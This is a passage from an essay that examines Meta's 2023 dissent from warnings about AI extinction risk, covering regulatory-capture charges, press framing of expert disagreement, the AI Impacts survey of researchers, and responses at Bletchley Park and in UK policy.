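"They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," LeCun told the Financial Times. The rest of the article makes it fairly clear that "they" were the leading technology companies. The competitors he had in mind were above all those who gave their models away. Gizmodo instead attributed the aim to AI sceptics and presented the remark as an attack on people like Hinton, who no longer worked for any of the leading technology companies.

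LeCun distinguished between the two groups in a long Twitter post at the end of October. According to The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward*, he accused some executives of "massive corporate lobbying" and Hinton, Bengio and Russell of giving the lobbyists ammunition through fear-mongering. The Decoder names the executives as Altman, Hassabis and Sutskever, while Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) names Amodei instead of Sutskever. LeCun himself feared that a handful of American and Chinese companies would end up controlling AI, with grave results for democracy and cultural diversity.

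He also argued that anyone who wants to regulate AI research must think the people doing it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. The same argument would apply to rules for cars and medical software, which LeCun supported without believing any such thing about the engineers who make them. Governments inspect the work of competent, decent people because such people make mistakes, and because competition can push them to take risks they would rather avoid.

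Andrew Ng, who had joined LeCun in opposing the six-month pause in April, supported the charge more cautiously. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to…* (Hogg, 2023) quotes an interview with the Australian Financial Review in which Ng said that many large companies "would find it convenient" not to compete with open models. Ng declined to talk specifically about Altman, his former student at Stanford, because "I can't read his mind". He thought no regulation would be better than the regulation then proposed.

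Hinton answered on Twitter that Ng was calling the risk of extinction a conspiracy by big technology companies. He wrote that one fact did not fit: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". This somewhat overstates the words Hogg quotes, in which Ng spoke of convenience, not conspiracy. But it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear came from the companies' lobbyists, because Hinton had given up a job at one of the companies that stood to gain. Bengio and Russell were professors, and they had pressed similar worries on LeCun in 2019, when there was no licensing scheme for language models that their warnings could promote.

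LeCun's charge of opportunism against the executives could be true even if Hinton is sincere. Economists call alliances between sincere and self-interested parties "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the preachers out of conviction and the liquor sellers for profit.

### What would prove it

The best evidence of regulatory capture would be internal messages in which executives doubted the danger or chose a rule because it would hurt rivals. The details of the rules the companies asked for would also help. A licence that costs every applicant the same is hardest on small firms, and a ban on publishing weights restricts open developers even if their models are harmless. A rule that applied only to the most powerful systems would look less suspicious, since the companies asking for it would be the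 first to have to obey it. A company that called for regulation in public but lobbied privately against any rule that would bind it would also raise suspicion.

The reports of LeCun's interview and posts contain no evidence of these kinds. He inferred his rivals' motives from what they stood to gain. Altman had asked the Senate to require licences, and OpenAI would probably have found one easier to get than a start-up would, so the suspicion was reasonable but unproven.

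Others made a stronger argument that did not depend on anyone's motives. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably concentrate power and could make society less safe. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for more regulation, wrote that summer that he was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture. If they were right, licensing might go wrong even if every executive who proposed it was honest and the danger was real. Their argument concerns which rules to adopt, and people who fear extinction have as much reason as anyone to take it seriously, because a captured regulator would be bad at preventing extinction.

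LeCun's charge about the motive for a warning does not show that the warning is false, though it is often taken to. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI is gravely dangerous, and a company that would profit from licensing tells you that it is. If the company would have said so whether or not it was true, you have learned nothing about the danger, and your estimate should stay at 10 percent rather than fall to 5.

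### Meta's own interest

Meta had plenty to gain from the opposite conclusion. Blumenthal and Hawley had already pointed out that LeCun, its chief AI scientist, called open models key to its commercial success. The Decoder suggested that Meta wanted Llama to become a kind of operating system for AI, as Google's Android is for phones, so that others would build on it and Meta could sell services around it. LeCun and Zuckerberg talked to senators about setting the standard for the industry. In a 2024 Chatham House talk, *Can Democracy Survive the Pace of Technology?*, Clegg said that other companies had to charge for their models to recover the cost, but Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling it was "not crucial to our commercial business model".

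Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away lost it few sales. Strict rules on publishing weights would have hurt Meta more than almost any other large company. Meta therefore had a reason to dismiss the fear of extinction whether or not the fear was justified. Its dismissal should also count for nothing by the test LeCun applied to his rivals. Both sides lobbied. Zuckerberg and LeCun had both put Meta's case to senators within one week in September.

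The Decoder thought LeCun deserved more credit, because a scientist of his standing could work wherever he liked and he had perhaps started Meta's open policy. His record supports this, since he held his views on openness and machine takeover years before Llama existed. He also repeated the charge of regulatory capture for years. The Decoder reported that, when he was reportedly preparing to leave Meta, he accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into regulating open models, after the company had warned of a large cyberattack carried out with AI. That accusation is more useful than his 2023 one because other people can check whether a study is sound.

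LeCun and Hinton were probably both sincere, then. The argument returns to whether people can keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and nobody's finances have any bearing on that question.

### Clegg on moral panics

Clegg focused more on public alarm than on his rivals' motives. The British government had invited politicians and AI companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Shortly before it opened, Clegg told an audience in London that he remembered the "moral panic about video games" in the 1980s, and that "there were moral panics about radio, the bicycle, the internet". Hogg took the remarks from the Times. Clegg also said that people had predicted ten years earlier that automation would leave no truck drivers by 2023, but that the United States was short of them.

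He also complained of a "Dutch auction" of risks, meaning that critics were competing to tell the most outlandish story. The phrase fits badly, because in a real Dutch auction the price falls until somebody accepts it.

Clegg chose four examples that suited his argument. People also raised the alarm about asbestos, leaded petrol and cigarettes, often against the assurances of the companies that sold them, and they were right. A list of false alarms shows only that false alarms happen. To estimate how likely a new alarm is to be false, you would also need to count the true ones, among technologies that resemble AI in the ways that matter.

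Even his own list is doubtful. Radio did not corrupt the young as some people feared, but governments used it to spread hatred, most terribly in Rwanda in 1994. As for the internet, Warner had told LeCun six weeks earlier that Congress regretted failing to regulate social media, which is Meta's business. The truck driver example is different because that forecast was about timing. Its failure after ten years shows that the forecasters were hasty, as LeCun said AI researchers usually are, but not that trucks will always need drivers.

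It also matters who gave the warning. The signatories of the Extinction Statement included two of the three scientists most honoured for the methods behind modern AI and the heads of three leading companies. These signatories may all have been wrong, but they were warning about a technology they had helped develop, whereas the people who worried about bicycles were seldom the engineers who designed them.

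History is also harder to use against this particular fear, because nobody would be left to record a warning of human extinction that came true. The failure of extinction predictions so far is therefore weaker evidence than the failure of predictions about smaller disasters, which people would have survived and recorded.

The comparison does have some use. Newspapers had illustrated stories about AI with the Terminator for years, and a frightened public may demand bad laws. Clegg recalled in his 2024 talk that he had asked Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the summit, whether an ordinary "Mrs Miggins" would be keener on AI or more terrified of it after two days of such coverage. He was sure she would be more worried. This is a sensible question about how politicians should talk, but it is separate from whether the public had reason to worry, and in the same talk Clegg allowed that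 the "distant apocalypse" might happen.

Clegg did take some AI risks seriously. On the day the summit opened, LBC's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023) reported that he had advised governments to prepare for AI to interfere with the coming year's votes. By the time of his Chatham House talk, dozens of countries had voted, and he found it "striking" how little effect AI had had, though he cautioned that this could change overnight. He had called for preparation before anyone had seen AI do much damage to elections, and this was reasonable even though the damage was small. People who worried about extinction were asking for that risk to be taken seriously in the same way.

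### The Mozilla statement

On 31 October, the day before the summit, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. LeCun, Ng and Meta's Joelle Pineau signed it. Over 1,500 people had signed within about a week, according to Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), and the total later passed 1,800.

The text acknowledges that criminals can abuse open models and careless developers can misuse them, but says the same is true of closed ones. It calls the idea that tight private control is the only way to prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warns that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power, and ends by calling openness "an antidote, not a poison". In July, Clegg had called openness the best antidote to fears about AI.

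Mozilla's list of signatories was much less commercial than the one on Meta's own statement of support that summer. It included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji who had spent years documenting harm done by AI. Few of them had any reason to help Meta. Interested parties also signed, including three people from Mistral, a French company that released open models, and France's minister for digital affairs.

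The signatories endorsed a narrower position than LeCun's own. They said they held different views on how to manage and release open models, and the text does not mention extinction. Like Meta's statement in July, it was compatible with the Extinction Statement, so signing it did not imply agreement with LeCun about the risk.

Mozilla's own commentary was closer to his complaint. In it, Mozilla warned that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose rules that would shut down open-source AI. But Mozilla rejected the choice between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear", and said that companies could also twist open source to consolidate their power. The signatories included Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which disputed Meta's right to call Llama 2 open source.

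## How the press described expert opinion, and what surveys found

Most people who knew that Meta's leaders rejected the warnings had read it in a news article, which usually also quoted someone who was frightened of AI. Readers learned that experts disagreed, but seldom how many held each view. Depending on what they read in 2023, they could have concluded that half of the AI field agreed with LeCun, or a third of it, or hardly anyone.

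### From a parenthesis to a dispute

In the New York Times on 30 May, Roose mentioned LeCun's missing signature only in a parenthesis and gave no reasons for it. Further down, he mentioned "some skeptics" who thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity, but named none of them.

Two weeks later, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), an article in Fortune, reported on a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale University summit. Thirty-four percent said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, and another 8 percent said it could happen in as little as five. The headline contrasted these executives with LeCun, "one 'A.I. godfather'" who found the idea preposterous. But the other 58 percent said that it could never happen and that they were "not worried", so LeCun agreed with most of the executives polled. The poll also provided little evidence about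 expert opinion, since the respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola.

In July Taylor began an article about Clegg with the words "Experts may be divided". On the sceptical side were LeCun and more than 1,300 experts who had come together to calm fears of "evil robot overlords". That was nearly four times as many people as had signed the Extinction Statement on its release, so a reader who compared the two totals might have thought most experts were sceptics.

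ABC News came closest to presenting the two sides as equal. Its headline on 21 July, as reproduced by the AI Now Institute, included the phrase "dispute over threat of extinction". It quoted Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor who brings chief executives together, as saying that "experts are split on this". The Yale poll he had presented to CNN the month before was a survey of executives.

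By November, Hogg was describing Meta's Clegg in Fortune as "among a minority of tech execs unreservedly backing the potential for AI", but gave no count. "Minority" was fair if it meant the companies building the most powerful models, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the Extinction Statement. For chief executives in general, Fortune's own figures from June suggested the opposite. "Unreservedly" was wrong, since Clegg had supported regulation and was warning governments about AI and elections that same week.

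None of these five articles cited a survey of AI researchers, although one was available. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had surveyed 738 researchers in summer 2022, and 48 percent of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more.

### Two godfathers against one

Journalists found it most convenient to describe the debate as a split between the three "godfathers" of AI, with Hinton and Bengio worried and LeCun not. This description was accurate and easy to remember, and it let reporters convey a scientific disagreement without explaining the science.

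Press coverage also made the disagreement look like a yes-or-no dispute over whether AI would kill everyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the danger from other sources: 10 to 20 percent for Hinton, 20 percent for Bengio and less than 0.01 percent for LeCun. Such figures are rough and do not always refer to the same catastrophe. Taken at face value, though, they show that all three men thought humanity would probably survive. All three also expected machines to become more intelligent than people, but they disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of those machines. The difference between 20 percent and almost nothing matters a great deal for policy.

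A reader who took the three researchers as a sample of the field would have concluded that two-thirds of researchers were alarmed and one-third thought the alarm absurd. This framing left out people who thought the risk was small but worth some effort, and critics who disliked both Meta and talk of extinction.

### Sceptics who were no friends of Meta

ABC News quoted LeCun next to Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, who thought that much of the talk about extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". They had different reasons for their views, though the article makes them sound like allies. Myers West said that the forecasts lacked specifics and that systems like ChatGPT were "akin to applied statistics" and could not understand anything more deeply. LeCun also thought little of language models, but he was trying to build machines that would surpass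 people and expected the field to succeed. Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, told ABC News that looking only to the future meant neglecting harm already happening. Every expert the network interviewed wanted the government to regulate AI, whatever they thought of extinction. ABC News did not interview LeCun and took his words from MIT Technology Review.

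Many critics saw the Extinction Statement as advertising. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who called it "a 'look at me' by software people" and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were the real risks. The Los Angeles Times (2023) repeated a remark by its columnist Brian Merchant that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects the critics' reasons. They argue that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, attracts investors, gives executives a leading part in writing the rules, and shifts regulators' attention from the systems on sale to imaginary future ones.

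This complaint resembles LeCun's charge of regulatory capture, but LeCun was defending the freedom to publish models, while the critics wanted officials to talk about low pay, stolen data and privacy. Meta was as open to criticism on those subjects as any of its rivals. The editors of *Nature*, who also had no model to promote, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

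*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the factual claim that fear of extinction distracts people from present harm into steps, and finds several of them doubtful. Critics say, for instance, that talk of existential risk drove up investment in AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Russell told ABC News that governments can deal with present and future dangers together, as they do with climate change, and called the idea that they must choose "actually poisonous".

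The experts who worried about AI also differed in their views. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with experts who had signed the March letter calling for a pause. James Koppel worried most about existential risk, but many others, such as Moshe Vardi, were far more concerned with present problems and signed because they thought AI was too important to leave to the market. It would therefore have been wrong to report that everyone who signed the letter feared extinction.

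### Who gets quoted

Researchers have analysed thousands of news articles about AI, mostly to measure how hopeful or frightening the coverage was. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after ChatGPT's release using frame semantics, a method that sorts sentences by the kind of situation their words evoke. Warnings made up a much larger share of the coverage after the release. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what was at risk. Such vague wording helps explain how readers could take LeCun's ridicule of one scenario, a takeover within minutes, as a dismissal of the whole subject.

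*Less hype, more drama*, a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, examined AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023, according to the University of Manchester's summary. All three newspapers commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães and Smit found less hype than they had been led to expect and more drama, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over a technology whose arrival the newspapers treated as inevitable. A public dispute between old friends who had shared a prize fit that kind of coverage.

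Extinction was nevertheless a fairly small part of the news about AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 27 countries, existential risk ranks fifth of six kinds of risk, ahead of only environmental damage. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies were cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses than about speculative futures. These findings are hard to reconcile with Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which complained that doomsday scenarios flooded the media in 2023. Its best example is TIME's cover that June, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Both could be partly right, because an average over all AI news would hide a few weeks of intense coverage, and people remember a dramatic magazine cover longer than routine reporting.

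Fortune, which published the articles about LeCun and Clegg, was also one of the larger sources of American articles in the sample used by *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). It supplied 593 of the 7,983 articles, more than any outlet except Forbes. The New York Times supplied 366.

The best figures on who gets quoted come from the following year. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined the New York Times's AI coverage from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The rest included academics, officials and campaigners. Articles tended to present industry employees simply as experts and people from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* likewise concludes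 from earlier research that industry sources tend to lead the coverage.

If reporters worked the same way in 2023, that would explain Meta's prominence. Very few people at leading AI companies would tell a journalist that the fear was nonsense, and LeCun was famous, quotable and on Twitter every day. Myers West or Rofer could express similar doubts, but only as outsiders. This is an inference from one newspaper's general coverage of AI, in which extinction was a minor topic.

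None of these studies was designed to count how often reporters used a Meta executive as the sceptic about extinction. In *SCI-FI-PILLED MALE MYTH-MAKING*, a master's dissertation on British news, Horváthová (2025) observed that research on AI in the media had neglected existential risk altogether. The articles quoted above therefore show how some reporters used LeCun and Clegg, but not how typical this was.

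### What readers made of it

It is even harder to tell whether reports of disagreement changed anyone's mind. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 participants were shown headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and reading about catastrophe did not change that. This is good evidence against the argument that extinction warnings distract the public from immediate harms. But the headlines presented one view at a time, so the experiments do not show how readers respond when they learn that experts disagree.

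According to the gateway belief model, people who hear that scientists agree on something first revise their idea of what scientists think, then their own beliefs, and finally their support for a policy. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. If the model also works in reverse, news of a split among the godfathers of AI would have made readers less sure that experts saw a grave danger, and so less supportive of strict rules. That is plausible, but the experiments concerned beneficial uses of AI, and disagreement may not simply have the opposite effect of consensus. Learning that experts cannot agree on whether a technology is deadly might make people more anxious.

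Live events offer weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after an event at Harvard University, 60 percent of the people who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. There were very few self-described experts, and the only changes among them were downward. The audience was not typical, since 96 percent of respondents agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a national poll. The Munk Debate was a closer test of the effect of disagreement, because its audience heard LeCun and Bengio argue in person. Support for the motion fell by three points.

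None of these experiments isolates the effect of Meta's dissent, so claims that LeCun calmed or misled the public are guesses. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by randomly assigning readers to three versions of the same article about the Extinction Statement. The first would leave out the sceptics, the second would quote LeCun and name his employer, and the third would attribute the same words to a university professor. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of Meta's dissent, and comparing the last two would show how much of that effect depended on the speaker working for a large company.

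### Asking the researchers themselves

AI Impacts repeated its survey between 5 and 24 October 2023, just before the Bletchley Park summit. It was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that they contacted about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and that 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. Unlike a list of signatures, the survey shows how many people were asked.

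Almost everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant also received, at random, one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

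| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

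In the third row, the median probability of extinction through loss of control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. Extinction through loss of control cannot be the more likely of the two, because it is only one of those routes. Different people answered the two questions, but chance is probably not the whole explanation, because the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. Either way, these are rough estimates, and a newspaper that reports "5 percent" as a measurement is claiming too much.

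After news outlets ran headlines in early January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, Scientific American collected other criticisms of the survey in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had refused to take part, objecting that some questions told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. His description fits the first question in the table, but the other three make no such assumption, and they produced higher figures. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would kill anyone. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that worry about existential risk.

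The low response rate is the most serious problem in principle. The share of all invited researchers who would put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, to about 91 percent, if they would all have answered 10 percent or more. The truth is probably much closer to the published result than to either extreme. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and 95 percent of the people who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. Fear of extinction is unlikely to be the reason they took part.

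But if people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same answer as everyone else, the survey is better evidence of what researchers think than of how large the danger is. Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis. The respondents' other forecasts were also inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to outperform people at every task, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

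### Neither doom nor dismissal

A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more and at least half gave 5 percent or less, not that researchers agreed on 5 percent. On the general question, 42 percent of them gave less than 5 percent, 20 percent gave at least 5 but less than 10, and 38 percent gave 10 or more.

Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent thinks survival is 19 times as likely, so a median of 5 percent can't mean that experts expect extinction. On the general question, the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9 percent. At most 18 percent of respondents can have put it at 50 percent or higher, because 18 percent answering 50 would produce a mean of 9 even if everyone else answered zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4 percent for the 100-year question, so at most 29 percent can have answered 50 or higher there.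 On both questions, then, at least seven researchers in ten thought catastrophe less likely than not. Sixty-eight percent thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

But the same answers also rule out the opposite claim, that hardly any expert believes in the danger. Even among the respondents who expected more good than bad from AI, nearly half gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. People do not normally ignore a risk of disaster that large. An engineer who gave an aircraft a 5 percent chance of crashing would not be considered a sceptic about the danger, and few people would board it.

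Most of the survey's questions covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability respondents gave. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. The survey is therefore better evidence of concern about existential risk than of concern about human extinction specifically, a distinction mostly missing from the headlines of January 2024.

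### LeCun's claim about his colleagues

In his long Twitter post at the end of October 2023, a few days after the survey closed, LeCun also claimed that very few of his academic colleagues believed in doomsday scenarios. He was right that most researchers were not believers if believing means thinking catastrophe more likely than not, though up to 18 or 29 percent might have thought so, depending on the question. But he was wrong if it means thinking the risk serious enough to guard against, since more than half of the respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 70 percent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research.

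He specified academics. AI Impacts checked whether they worry less than industry researchers, and both groups gave medians of at least 5 percent.

LeCun could have cited other answers in his favour. Fifty-five percent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This seems to fit the face palming he had described in May, but a respondent can think the public misunderstands AI and still put the risk at 5 or 10 percent.

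Researchers also had mixed views on LeCun's old argument with Russell. Grace and colleagues gave them a summary of Russell's concern that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. In general, however, they did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems, so LeCun's view that it could wait had considerable support.

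Smaller surveys, which Grace and colleagues review, give LeCun more support. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 64 percent disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72 percent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 percent were pessimistic. Both results contradict the idea that the profession was frightened. But even before ChatGPT existed, 36 percent of the linguists thought a catastrophe on that scale was plausible, which is more than "very few".

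LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 percent was at least 500 times lower than the survey median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Hendrycks's estimate above 80 percent, far higher than the median. Each said publicly that many colleagues agreed with him. The survey found that many researchers shared some of Hendrycks's concern and some of LeCun's optimism, often at the same time.

### Surveys since 2023

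Later research is more informative about why experts disagree than about how many hold each view. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were the least concerned. Good arguments may persuade people who study a danger, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study it. Lack of familiarity also cannot explain every skeptic's view, since LeCun had debated Russell and Bengio at length and knew their arguments well.

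AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ*. The *FAQ* also discusses a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had about 4,250 respondents, but its response rate of only 4 percent makes it more vulnerable to bias. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its standard of comparison. It put the survey's extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got a median of 10 percent, with far less spread than among the human experts. The models had learned from much of the same published writing, so their answers do not amount to 241 new opinions.

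Forecasters outside the field give somewhat lower numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that as of March 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 points. The best-known figures for AI researchers themselves date from October 2023, before the most striking advances in the technology.

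### Was it false balance?

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or the experts overwhelmingly favour one. Journalists did this for years by pairing climate scientists with people who denied that humans were warming the planet. Some people who feared AI thought LeCun was getting the same undeserved platform. Freethink made nearly the opposite complaint, that the press had let a small movement of worried people frame the debate.

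The spread of AI researchers' answers shows that they had no consensus for a reporter to distort, so the comparison with climate change fails. A journalist who wrote that experts were divided was right, and leaving LeCun out would have misled readers more than quoting him did. He was also one of the most accomplished scientists in the field, which was rarely true of the people newspapers quoted to deny climate change.

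The stronger criticism is that reporters chose extreme positions to represent the division. An article that sets "we may all die" against "preposterously ridiculous" leaves out the middle of the range, where a large share of researchers were. ABC News, for example, quoted Hendrycks as saying that without international coordination extinction was "more likely than not", then moved on to LeCun. Most researchers would have rejected Hendrycks's statement as a forecast, and most gave estimates far above LeCun's. Nobody in the article said that AI would probably turn out well but had perhaps a one in 20 chance of ending terribly, which was close to the typical view in AI Impacts' survey the summer before.

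## How Meta's dissent figured in government decisions

Meta presented its dissent to governments directly. Zuckerberg and LeCun made the case to US senators in September 2023. LeCun and Clegg took it to the Bletchley Park summit in November, and other Meta staff argued it before official inquiries in London and Washington. It is less clear whether any government acted differently as a result.

Meta could have influenced governments in three ways. Officials might have begun to say that experts disagreed about extinction, protected the freedom to publish model weights, or come to suspect that companies asking for strict rules wanted regulatory capture. Meta's influence on any of these is documented if officials cited Meta, LeCun or Clegg on the point, plausible if they reached a view that Meta had pressed on them but credited nobody, and absent if they credited only other people or decided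 the opposite. A citation doesn't prove that Meta persuaded anyone, since officials often cite a company for something they already believed. If Clegg persuaded a minister in private, no citation would record it.

### Sunak's speech and the turn to safety

A week before the summit, the British prime minister publicly acknowledged the disagreement. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told a Royal Society audience that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely and extreme cases. He quoted the Extinction Statement and attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. He then said that people did not need to lose sleep over this, that there was "a real debate", and that "some experts think it will never happen at all".

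LeCun fits that description as well as anyone, since he had called the fear preposterous in the Financial Times the week before. But Sunak named no sceptics, and he could have meant many others. The University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, who pointed out that extrapolation often gives results no better than random and doubted the value of long-range thinking about AI. Meta could plausibly have influenced Sunak's sentence, but so could many other people.

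Despite the disagreement, Sunak argued that even if the risks were unlikely, their consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act when "so many of the biggest developers" were warning of them. Many big developers had given that warning without Meta, so the company's missing signatures did little to weaken his argument. To reduce the uncertainty, he announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for every kind of risk up to the most extreme, and proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the one on climate change, to report on the state of the science.

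Sunak also refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. This resembles LeCun's argument that nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930. But a government that wants investment would probably say this anyway, and Sunak called the presumption in favour of innovation a point of principle.

British policy throughout 2023 is better evidence than one sentence in a speech. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) sets out the sequence. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce meant to speed up the development of Britain's own AI capability and encourage adoption as well as safety. In June, a week after the Extinction Statement, Sunak announced the summit on AI safety. In July the government disbanded its AI Council, whose job had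 included promoting the use of AI in business. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. The government thus moved towards the people Meta was arguing against during the months when Meta argued most loudly.

### The optimists at Bletchley

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" among three groups. One group feared extinction, a case Stuart Russell had made eloquently before the summit. The optimists took a benign view of the technology's dangers, which Martin says Meta promoted "in force", through LeCun on the science and Clegg on the politics. The middle group, which included Martin, saw AI as a set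 of useful technologies with separate and manageable problems. He thought this group probably leaned towards the optimists.

Martin's account shows that governments heard Meta's dissent at the summit and that at least one well-placed participant treated it as a main position in the debate, but it doesn't show that Meta changed the outcome. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Martin found that the text lacked detail, but a first agreement that included both China and the United States would probably have lacked detail whatever LeCun said.

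Martin thought even "the wildest optimist" would accept some monitoring of existential risk, so the practical dispute was over how governments should divide limited money and attention. He warned that they had misjudged this a decade or two earlier, when they prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and paid less attention to the faulty software that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale.

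That is a useful warning about neglecting ordinary harm, but governments have also neglected extreme threats. Before 2020, many had prepared poorly for a severe pandemic, which experts had predicted for years. Neither case shows which kind of threat AI is. Martin wrote that leaders would eventually have to decide whether to put extinction at the centre of policy, and that they had not decided at Bletchley. If Meta contributed to that delay, so did the many participants who thought like Martin.

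### "Exaggerated" concerns

The House of Lords committee went much further than Sunak. In February 2024, after taking evidence from 41 expert witnesses, it concluded that concerns about existential risk were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers" from more immediate priorities. It also said the government had recently "pivoted too far" towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. As a committee of the upper house of Parliament, it can advise ministers but not bind them.

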